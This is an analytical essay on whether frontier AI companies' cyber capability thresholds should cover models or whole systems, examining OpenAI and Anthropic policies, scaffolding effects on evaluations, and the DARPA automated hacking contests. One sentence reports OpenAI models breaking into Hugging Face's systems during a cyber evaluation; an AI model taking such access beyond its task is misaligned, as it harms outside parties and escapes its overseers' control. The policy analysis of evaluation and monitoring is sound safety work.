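# Should cyber capability thresholds apply to AI models or to whole systems?

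## The question and the terms it depends on

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety policies, which set out how they will check a new model for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. For cyber attack, among other dangers, the policies describe levels of skill, and each company promises to take further precautions if its model reaches one of them.

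The descriptions mostly concern what a model can do, but someone who wants to find flaws in software rarely uses a model alone. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run two competitions for machines that find and repair software flaws without human help. The first ended in 2016, before large language models were available to the teams. If a good part of cyber ability comes from such machinery, a company could test its model, judge it harmless, and be wrong about what people can do with it. Some people therefore propose applying thresholds to whole systems. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "model", "system" and "apply" mean.

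### One model, two results

A *model* is a trained neural network that turns inputs into outputs. Its *weights* are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them has the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the public can download, and the company that releases it cannot take it back.

Business programming offers a harmless example of what surrounds a model. Little code is public in ABAP, the programming language of SAP's business software, so language models have had less of it to learn from than they have of Python. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (Wallraven, Westenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 180 small ABAP programming tasks. GPT-5, a model from 2025, solved about 19% of them at the first attempt. On that attempt it only answered a question about code, and nothing around it let it check whether the answer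 worked.

A short program then did what a human programmer would do at this point. It put the model's code on an SAP server, compiled it, ran tests, and sent any error message back to the model with a request for a corrected version. After up to five such rounds, GPT-5 had solved 77%, with no change to its weights.

The short program is a *scaffold*, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions or repeated attempts. A scaffold is often called an agent harness. A *system* is one or more models together with their scaffold, conventional tools, computing budget and access to targets. In the ABAP experiment, the system was GPT-5, the script, the SAP server with its compiler and tests, and a limit of five rounds.

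The 58-point gain depended on a model able to use an error message as well as on the scaffold, since smaller models that got the same feedback ended well below GPT-5. The tests also contributed to the gain by showing the model where it had gone wrong. This setup favored the model, because the same tests determined whether it had succeeded.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) reports a harder test. Models wrote engineering calculations, first in one pass and then inside scaffolds that let them run and revise the code. They had to devise their own checks, and the researchers graded the final code separately. Claude Opus 5 got all three attempts right 65.9% of the time in one pass and 77.1% of the time with the simpler scaffold, a much smaller gain, and some models did worse with a scaffold than in one pass. The best result, 88.8%, came from an exploratory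 set-up in which one agent wrote the code and another tested it.

The boundary between a model and a system is not fully settled. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model". They propose a distinction close to the one above, in which the model is the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system adds at least an interface to the outside world. Standing instructions stored with a product and a database that the product consults both belong to the system. By the same logic, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system, an example that Bengio and colleagues use.

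For cyber purposes, the definition of a system also has to include the computing budget and the access to targets. The same model, GPT-5, scored 19% on ABAP programming with no rounds of feedback and 77% with up to five. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as what something can do, and how well, "in specific conditions". So we can't say how good GPT-5 is at ABAP without specifying the conditions.

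### Finding flaws by machine

Some conventional tools in a cyber system are powerful without a neural network. *Fuzzing*, for example, means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. To fuzz an image viewer, a tester feeds it millions of slightly damaged image files and keeps those that make it crash. Modern fuzzers also keep any file that reaches a part of the program no earlier file reached, and make further variations on it, so the search gradually reaches deeper parts of the program.

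*Symbolic execution* treats parts of a program's input as unknowns and solves for them, as in algebra. Suppose the viewer crashes only when a certain 32-bit number in the file has one exact value. A fuzzer guessing blindly has about one chance in four billion on each try. Symbolic execution follows the program to the point where it checks the number, then solves for the value that passes the check. But the computation required grows very quickly, because thirty yes-or-no branches in a row allow up to 2^30 routes through the program, about a billion. The two methods therefore work well together, since fuzzing explores the program with little computation and symbolic execution solves the checks that fuzzing can't get past.

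A *proof of vulnerability* is an input that triggers a flaw and produces a visible effect. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the second DARPA competition, gives a crash as the typical case. Such an input shows that the flaw is real and can be used to test a repair. Turning a crash into control of somebody's computer is a separate step that is often hard and sometimes impossible, so proofs of vulnerability should not be counted as working attacks.

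A *cyber reasoning system* combines such methods to find, prove and repair flaws with no human involved. The 2016 systems used techniques like fuzzing and symbolic execution on simplified programs, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on an entry in the later contest. Teams in that contest added language models and worked on real open-source software.

### What a capability threshold does

A *capability threshold* is a described level of ability at which a policy requires further assessment or stronger safeguards. A developer that sets one promises to take those steps if its model reaches that level.

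The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes three alternatives to capability thresholds. A company can limit the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, which matter most but which nobody can estimate reliably. It can limit the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. Or it can specify a harmful outcome and assess how much the AI would contribute to it. Most cyber policies use capability thresholds as a compromise, because capability is easier to measure than risk and is a better guide to risk than computing power.

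The wording varies by company, but most cyber thresholds are based on two abilities: helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out an attack from start to finish without human involvement. Nearly every company also mentions *zero-days*, which are flaws unknown to the software's maintainers.

Once a model crosses the threshold, the company may have to assess it further, add safeguards, or restrict its development or release. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, automatically filtering users' requests and the model's replies, and giving vetted security professionals access before anyone else. Companies often also tighten security around the model's weights.

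No single score determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum recommends weighing many evaluations together, but acknowledges that it remains unclear which combination of evidence is needed. Several thresholds also depend on words such as "significant" or "meaningful" help, so the company has to judge how much help qualifies. That judgement is important because a model that falls below the threshold can be released with ordinary protections.

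### Testing, rating and binding

To say that a threshold "applies to models" runs together three decisions, which a policy could make separately.

Applying a threshold requires choosing what to test. Weights alone do nothing, so every test runs some system, even if the scaffold is little more than a chat window. Cyber evaluators usually add much more than that. In a capture-the-flag exercise, where an AI agent tries to solve security puzzles in an isolated environment, they typically supply hacking tools and a scaffold to find the most that the model could do. Evaluators call this *elicitation*, and it can also include prompting and extra training.

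The policy then has to choose what to *rate*, meaning what it declares to have high or low capability. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a coding benchmark in one scaffold and 55.4% in another, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, treats such results as a property of the whole system, of which the model is one component. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends that evaluators who want to rate the model run it in several scaffolds and report how far the conclusions change. For those who want to rate the product people will use, it treats the product's scaffold as part of what they are measuring. Either choice is reasonable, but a company that tests a model in one scaffold and publishes a verdict on the model is inferring the model's capability from a single setup, and that inference can be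 wrong.

Last, the policy has to choose what to *bind*. Duties fall on people and companies, but each duty concerns some object, and the object largely determines who has to act. A duty to guard the weights falls on whoever holds them, while a duty to watch how customers use an automated security product falls on whoever runs the product, who may have rented the model from somebody else. A Chinese court has already had to draw this line. In a case that Sun and colleagues describe, it found the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, guilty of producing obscene material. The court held the developers at fault, rather than the underlying model, because components of the application had elicited the behaviour.

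Company policies bind the company that wrote them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticizes the leading policies for specifying the developer's duties at each level of capability but barely addressing which customers and other outsiders should get access to that capability.

What is tested, what is rated and what the duties cover can differ. A company could test its model inside the strongest system its engineers can build, rate the model by the best result, and accept duties over every product that contains it. That could be called a threshold on models or on systems, and the label matters less than the three choices.

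### The argument in five steps

The case for moving thresholds from models to systems runs as follows.

1. Safety policies apply thresholds to models.
2. Much cyber capability comes from what people build around the model.
3. Tests of models do not capture it.
4. So the policies miss dangerous capability.
5. So thresholds should attach to whole systems.

Step 1 is a claim about documents, and the distinction between testing, rating and binding already complicates it. The Frontier Model Forum writes of what "an AI model or system" can do, as if the difference between the two didn't matter.

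Step 2 is a claim about quantities, and the evidence for it outside security is mixed. The ABAP result supports it. By contrast, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks in three scaffolds and found that the choice of model explained 2.7% of the variance in success and the choice of scaffold 0.3%. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is at most 0.25, so these shares correspond to a typical spread of no more than about eight percentage points between models and three between scaffolds. However, one model used twice as many tokens (the units of text that models process) per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

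Part of the conflict arises because the experiments compared different things. All three scaffolds let the model run code and try again, so that comparison was between reasonably well-equipped setups, whereas the ABAP experiment compared equipment with none. An average score can also hide a change that matters for security. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that a scaffold can change which tasks get solved without raising the overall score, and an attacker may need only one particular flaw.

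Step 3 is too strong if it means that evaluators test bare models, since they do supply tools. It has to mean that their scaffolds, budgets and practice targets fall short of what others will build or use later, which is plausible and a matter of degree. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno adds that the user's skill and the time available also affect the result.

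Even a large shortfall does not establish step 4. Let C(test) be the capability a model shows in the evaluators' system, C(use) its capability in the best system built later, and T the threshold. The policy misses dangerous capability only when C(test) < T ≤ C(use). If the threshold were 50% on the coding tasks above, the policy would miss GPT-5's ability to write ABAP, which measured 19% in the test and 77% in use. Claude Opus 5 would exceed the threshold on the engineering problems in both cases, so a policy that tested it without a scaffold would have reached the right verdict. The threshold also has to mark a dangerous capability. By Musheno's standard, a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, and many impressive skills do not.

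Even if step 4 is true, step 5 does not follow from it alone, because better model tests might also close the gap. Evaluators can raise C(test) by putting more effort into elicitation, with better tools, more attempts and several scaffolds. For GPT-5 and ABAP, five rounds with a compiler would have been enough to close the gap.

A company can also act early, at T − b, where b is a safety buffer for improvements that come after the test. The buffer is certain to work if b is at least as large as C(use) − C(test), but nobody knows that difference on the day of the test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on how they allow for such improvements. It gave one company whose policy mentions a "safety buffer" only 25% on that criterion, and asked for more detail on how the company ensures that the buffer is wide enough. Buffers suit small gaps, such as the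 one in the engineering example, where a buffer of 11 points would be enough and would put the trigger at 39%. The ABAP example would need a buffer of 58 points, which would put the trigger below zero, so every model would set it off.

Neither remedy covers a system that gets most of its ability from fuzzing and symbolic execution. Such a system may contain a weak model or, like the machines of 2016, none at all, so even the most thorough test of a frontier model would not reveal what the system can do.

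## What company safety policies say they measure

The policies behind step 1, the claim that thresholds apply to models, differ widely. OpenAI has two detailed cyber thresholds and applied both in 2026. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for weapons, sabotage and automated research, but none for cyber.

### OpenAI's two cyber levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks cybersecurity and two other kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind has a High and a Critical level.

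A model is rated High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit how many attacks people can carry out. It can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

A model can also reach Critical in two ways. A "tool-augmented model" reaches it if, without human help, it can find zero-days and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity and in many well-defended critical systems. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

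"Tool-augmented" is the only phrase in the cyber thresholds that refers to anything besides the model. But meeting the other conditions also requires tools, since a model can't attack anything without a scaffold. Both the High and Critical thresholds therefore describe a model inside a system, even where the text refers only to "the model".

OpenAI uses "model" and "system" inconsistently. It introduces thresholds as descriptions of what "an AI system" might do, defines the cyber category as an ability of "an AI model", requires safeguards for "covered systems", and promises to test "every covered model". These differences probably weren't meant to matter. OpenAI's testing instructions are a better guide to what it is rating.

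### The model as an attacker would have it

OpenAI wants its tests to approximate everything a determined attacker could get out of the model. Evaluators are supposed to use the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI plans to release the weights, evaluators should also fine-tune the model, since attackers could do the same.

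ChatGPT users get a model that refuses some requests, behind filters that block others. The evaluators test the same model with the refusals removed and better tools added. The system they test is more dangerous than the product and more capable than the model on its own, so the policy already includes much of what critics of model thresholds ask for.

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests, but the rating also depends on other evidence, which an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs with the test results. The group can ask for slower and more expensive work, such as assessments by outside experts. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

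OpenAI also accepts that scaffolds improve. It treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use, which means that C(use) may be larger than C(test) in the notation used earlier. OpenAI says it accounts for this uncertainty, but doesn't say how much it allows for. It also promises to follow new techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed.

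The testing rules don't fix a computing budget or a number of attempts either, and "best presently-available" is ambiguous. It could mean a simple loop in which the model runs commands and reads the output, or a full cyber reasoning system in which fuzzers run for days and the model helps when they get stuck. An evaluator who used the simple loop could claim to have followed the rule, and a critic could reasonably reply that the strongest system had not been tested.

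Using the full cyber reasoning system would raise a different problem. Suppose the system combines a weak model with excellent fuzzers, and it finds and exploits zero-days in many critical programs. On a literal reading of OpenAI's threshold, the weak model is Critical, because a tool-augmented model has done this. Any other model in its place would be Critical too, which can't be what OpenAI intends.

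A rule elsewhere in the framework better indicates OpenAI's intention, which is to measure what frontier AI adds to earlier tools. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. Fuzzing, symbolic execution and the machines from DARPA's first competition all existed well before 2021, so whatever they could do is part of the baseline.

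I think this is a sensible question for an AI company to ask.

But the rule only determines which dangers OpenAI tracks. It gives evaluators no method for working out how much of a particular result came from the model and how much came from the tools.

### What calls for a new assessment

OpenAI's framework covers any deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. Examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, "any agentic system" that substantially advances the frontier (even if only OpenAI's staff use it), and any major change in how an existing model is deployed, such as releasing its weights. OpenAI may therefore have to assess a new scaffold around an old model, a case that the simple version of step 1 leaves out.

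The list covers only OpenAI's own deployments. If a security firm rents a model from OpenAI and builds a flaw-finder that outperforms everything OpenAI tested, nothing on the list applies, because OpenAI has deployed nothing new. The firm's product matters only as evidence about the model, under the looser promise to reassess as needed. An agent that brings a cheap model up to the level of the best existing one might also fall outside the list because it doesn't advance the frontier, even though the lower cost matters to attackers.

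In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules. The upper two of the framework's three cyber tiers largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds, including the words "tool-augmented model". In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

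OpenAI promises to update its risk assessment of models that fall under the EU's AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks no longer holds. Its examples of such grounds are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a serious incident, and riskier uses or "integrations into OpenAI's systems". Every six months, it will also consider whether its most capable models need an updated report.

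OpenAI won't consider an update necessary at the six-month check if "the model's capabilities have not materially changed". But outsiders might by then have built a scaffold that helps the model as much as compiler feedback helped GPT-5 with ABAP. In that case, the model's capabilities would be unchanged if capability is a property of the weights, but would have changed a lot if capability is what people can do with the model. The document doesn't settle which definition is right.

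### Anthropic's thresholds leave out cyber

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Its thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, new weapons of those kinds, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Version 2.2, from May 2025, listed cyber operations as an area to investigate but set no formal threshold for them.

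Anthropic words its thresholds in terms of "AI systems", but the term is weak evidence that they apply to whole systems rather than models. The threshold for new weapons depends on what a well-funded team could do "using the model", and the one for automated research depends partly on whether "our models" could replace Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to act independently and deceptively. A copy of a model with wide permissions inside an AI company might cross the threshold, while a copy of the same model that helps with homework would not. Anthropic calls its list "capability or usage" thresholds, and this one depends on usage. It shows that a company can define a threshold for a whole system, including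 its access, though Anthropic wrote this one for sabotage by an AI, not for attacks by its users.

Crossing a threshold also has weaker consequences than it once did. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to particular levels of protection regardless of what its competitors did. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. It does promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months.

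Those reports cover all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Anthropic will publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. A new scaffold around an old model does not by itself trigger an extra analysis, so the next regular report would have to cover it.

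For testing, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk but does not require any particular scaffold. Its first policy, from 2023, was more specific, with rules such as devoting 1% of computing power to elicitation. Anthropic found that specific methods could become outdated, so the 2024 version replaced these rules with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers. It also called for a new assessment after six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", which could include better scaffolds.

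A written requirement doesn't guarantee good tests. In a 2024 review still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought it probably hadn't greatly underestimated its models, and it began to track such gaps.

Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyber ability, so step 1 fails there. Anthropic may still address cyber risk in other ways. It describes the policy as focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most. It also deals with some legal requirements in separate documents and can add other dangers to its Risk Reports.

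### Differences across the industry

Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that it would equip models with scaffolds so that its tests would also reflect the systems people were likely to build with them. In its framework from the same month, Meta started from harmful outcomes, such as the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, and considered whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause them. This kind of threshold depends less on where the line between model and system is drawn, because the outcome is the same either way.

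The Frontier Model Forum found broad agreement on which cyber abilities matter, but it acknowledges that elicitation is not standardized. Two companies can therefore use nearly the same threshold and test for it with very different systems. Even the written requirements of OpenAI and Anthropic vary considerably:

| Policy | Object named | Scaffolds in testing | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
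| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "Model" for High; "tool-augmented model" or "model" for Critical | Best available | New frontier model, agent that advances the frontier, or major change in deployment |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Same terms in the upper two tiers | None specified; results are a lower bound | Evidence against the last assessment; six-monthly check |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | "AI systems", but no cyber threshold | None specified | Regular Risk Reports; significantly more capable or riskier model |

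### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The model was probably GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model. *GPT-5.4 System Card* describes the later model's cyber safeguards as an extension of those developed for GPT-5.3 Codex.

OpenAI says it has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Treating a model as High is therefore a weaker claim than finding that it is High. Under this practice, the company acts once it can no longer show that the model is below T, even if C(test) hasn't reached T. This works like a safety buffer of unstated size.

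In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had been rated High. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

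By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because Astra's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text, and it also found and used two zero-days. In separate expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

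The threshold requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, but the published evidence covers only a few pieces of software. Browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended programs, so it is a reasonable but unproven inference that the results extend to other hardened systems. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the scaffold or the full computing budget, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI used the best system available. OpenAI does say that the results reflect the access it gives through Daybreak Blue, a program for defensive security work, rather than the ordinary product.

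In both announcements, OpenAI restated the first Critical condition as something that a "model" can do, dropping "tool-augmented". But it explained the finding in terms of what Astra could do "with the right tools and access", and repeated those words in its *Safety overview* when it released the model as GPT-6 Astra later in September. OpenAI therefore still seems to have been rating the model with tools.

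### What the Critical rating changed

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI paused only some of its development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold but continued with smaller ones. The pauses were partly a response to a separate incident, in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.

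OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. By then it had put new safety and security requirements in place. Whether OpenAI followed the written rule depends on when those requirements became good enough to count as the safeguards the framework required, which OpenAI decided itself.

OpenAI's new requirements included monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, OpenAI extended this to every use of the model with tools. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI rates the model, but its monitoring requirement applies to the model and its tools together, at least inside the company.

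OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, and to expand access for defenders later. Other users would get a version with more refusals and filters. All of them would use a model with the same Critical rating, but the protections would depend on who they are and what they want to do.

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18 it promised to "evolve" the framework to reflect future models "and the environments in which they operate", which suggests more attention to systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. But OpenAI rated Astra under the existing levels two weeks later, and it was still using them in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both models met the Critical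 threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also keeps the 2025 framework's term "Tracked Categories". Even if OpenAI has finished the rewrite, it still rates individual models.

### How far step 1 holds

Step 1 is right about the ratings. OpenAI rates named models as High or Critical, and it documents new systems under the model they use. In late September, for example, OpenAI added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's system card about "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on the model (OpenAI, 2026).

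OpenAI's written policy calls for testing models with the strongest scaffold available, and its ratings are supposed to reflect what a model can do with that scaffold. The Astra announcement leaves out the details that would show how closely OpenAI's evaluators follow this rule. OpenAI's duties also cover agents, tools and access, but only where OpenAI controls them.

Astra is already rated Critical, OpenAI's highest level, so a better scaffold can't push it past another threshold. The risk of a wrong rating is greater for models below that level. If OpenAI rates a model High and a customer builds a system that brings it up to Critical, the model keeps the safeguards for High until OpenAI notices and reassesses it.

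## What the two DARPA competitions built and measured

The two DARPA competitions provide the best public evidence for step 2 of the argument, that much cyber capability comes from what people build around a model. The Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) ended in 2016, and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) ended in 2025. Only AIxCC involved language models. The two contests tested different skills, and neither tested everything an attacker has to do.

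### CGC: attacks on a simplified computer

More than 100 American teams registered for CGC, and seven reached the final. Their machines worked on programs for DECREE, a simplified operating system that DARPA built for the contest. Programs use system calls to get services from the operating system, such as opening a file or sending data. Linux has several hundred system calls, but DECREE had only seven, so an automated tool had much less to keep track of. The machines received compiled programs without their source code, which made the task harder.

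The final took place in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, lists 96 rounds in a little over nine hours. An air gap cut the machines off from outside help.

Brumley (2018) explains the rules in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*. A machine earned points when its exploit worked against another team's copy of a program, even if that team had patched it. The organizers also checked whether each patch was open to attack, whether the program still did its job, and how much the patch slowed it down. Teams could study one another's patches, try to get around them, and copy the ideas. It was therefore sometimes better to leave a flaw in place than to apply a patch that slowed the program by more than 5%.

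CGC used the term "proof of vulnerability" for these attacks. In AIxCC, a crash alone counts as one, so a CGC proof from 2016 shows more about attacking skill than an AIxCC proof from 2025, although the CGC attacks ran on a much simpler computer.

ForAllSecure, which Brumley co-founded with colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University, won with a machine called Mayhem. Its developers had specialized in symbolic execution but found that a mixture of methods beat any single one. Mayhem found 67% of its flaws by fuzzing and 33% by symbolic execution. These figures count only the method that finally exposed each flaw. Often symbolic execution first reached a promising part of the program, and the fuzzer then continued from there and found the flaw.

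Mayhem won the $2 million first prize even though it broke down. Zurier (2016) reported in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* that it had led for most of the contest and crashed more than halfway through. In *the only winning move*, an analysis of the contest data, fuzyll (2016) found that Mayhem did nothing for about the last 30 rounds and asked whether inaction had been the best strategy. The question was reasonable because the scoring system rewarded programs for staying fast and intact, so the final ranking is only a loose guide to which machine was best at breaking into software.

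DARPA (2016) wanted a proof of principle that cyber defense could work at machine speed, and it got one. This did not establish how good the machines were compared with people.

### Mayhem against people

The day after the final, the organizers of the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a large hacker convention, invited Mayhem to play against human teams for about 48 hours (DARPA, 2016). They changed their game to make this possible, making every challenge a DECREE program and giving all teams the scoring interface that the machines had used in CGC (LegitBS, *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores*).

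Mayhem came last of fifteen teams, with 72,047 points in the official scores from LegitBS (2016), the group that ran the contest. The team just above it scored 73,368, less than 2% more, and the winner, PPP, scored 113,555. Mayhem was ahead of some human teams during the contest, on two of the three days by Brumley's account.

Brumley also mentored PPP, so he could compare the team with Mayhem. At one point PPP suspected a line of code but couldn't work out how to exploit it. Mayhem could, because it could track a program state too complicated for a person to follow. But Mayhem only looked for the kinds of flaw its developers had programmed it to find, while people could invent new kinds of attack. PPP's members were some of the best hackers in the world, and Mayhem nearly kept up with them without a language model, though under conditions that favored it.

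Mayhem's developers also used it in a study of 37,391 ordinary programs from Debian, a version of Linux, and found 13,875 new bugs. For 250 of these, Mayhem produced an exploit that opened a command prompt, at a computing cost of about $21 each. A command prompt is of little use to someone who can already run the program, unless the program has special privileges or accepts data from strangers, so not all 250 exploits would let an attacker into other people's computers. But they were working exploits for real software, which AIxCC didn't require.

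### AIxCC: planted flaws in real software

DARPA ran AIxCC together with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. Forty-two teams entered. A semifinal in August 2024 reduced them to seven, and each finalist received $2 million, according to DARPA (2024). The finalists' systems started work in late June 2025, and the organizers announced the results in August.

The fullest account comes from Zhang and colleagues, who had the complete competition database. Several of them belonged to the winning team, but others worked for the organizers. The final lasted about 143 hours. Trail of Bits (2025), the runner-up, noted that the rules prohibited human interaction. The systems could use the internet only to reach approved commercial models and to get what they needed to build the software.

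Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on model credits. The teams used models from 2025 or earlier, such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are much less capable than the models of late 2026.

The challenges came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its projects come with *harnesses*, small programs that feed input to a chosen part of the software so a fuzzer can test it. Organizers sent out 53 challenges but scored only 48, because the other five had no harness. The 48 came from 24 projects, including curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic. The projects ranged from about 16,000 lines of code to 4.9 million.

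The scored challenges contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Organizers wrote most of them by hand, using past flaws as inspiration, so that a model couldn't recall the answer from its training data. A few of the 63 were real flaws that turned up while the organizers were preparing the challenges. Some challenges had no planted flaw and were included only to test whether the systems would find a new one.

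In 16 of the challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the code, and teams had twelve hours. The other 32 imitated the common task of checking whether a code change is safe. Teams saw the change and had six hours to find any flaw it introduced. This narrowed the search considerably, since the changes that contained planted flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long. Up to eight challenges could run at once, so a system also had to divide its money and computers among them.

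### What earned points

A system could submit four kinds of work:

- A proof of vulnerability was worth 1 to 2 points.
- A patch, worth 3 to 6 points, had to remove the flaw without breaking the program.
- An assessment, worth half a point to 1 point, was a verdict on a warning from a conventional code-checking tool. Organizers sent out 13 such warnings, of which five were false.
- A bundle linked a proof, patch or assessment that concerned the same flaw. A correct bundle could earn up to 7 points, and a wrong one could lose as many.

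The point values reflected how much work each submission would save a software maintainer. Immediate submissions earned full points and last-minute ones earned half, except for bundles, which teams could revise freely until the deadline.

A multiplier for accuracy then applied to each challenge. According to *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's report, the challenge score was

score = M × (proofs + patches + assessments + bundles).

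The penalties that Zhang and colleagues give fit the formula M = 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of a system's submissions that were correct and M is the share of its score that it kept. A system lost almost nothing at 90% accuracy, about 6% at 50%, and about 13% at 40%. It could therefore make some speculative submissions with little penalty, but not a large number of them.

In the semifinal, a system got credit for a patch only if it had also proved that the flaw existed, which disadvantaged systems that were better at fixing flaws than finding them. The organizers changed this rule for the final, where they tested each patch against the proofs from all seven teams, and people reviewed the patches afterwards.

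These rules suit a contest about defense, but they make the total score a poor measure of attacking ability. The winner got 78% of its points from patches and bundles and 20% from proofs of vulnerability. Unlike in CGC, the systems did not attack each other.

### Seven ways to combine models and tools

The finalists disagreed about whether AI should replace traditional tools or supplement them, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025). In practice, all seven used both language models and several fuzzers running in parallel, but they used the models for tasks that varied widely from team to team.

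Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, built Atlantis on the principle that any method was worth including if it found something the others missed. It had separate bug-finding subsystems for C and Java and a third that handled both. The subsystems shared useful inputs, and eight different agents wrote patches. The subsystem for both languages produced about 71% of the proofs of vulnerability that passed automatic checks, according to logs that the paper *ATLANTIS* describes as incomplete.

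Atlantis also included a component that combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts its share of Atlantis's results at 1.7%, compared with 33% for symbolic execution in Mayhem. The difference doesn't show how much the method itself had declined, because other parts of Atlantis may have found flaws that this component would otherwise have caught, and real software has many more paths for symbolic execution to follow than a DECREE program does.

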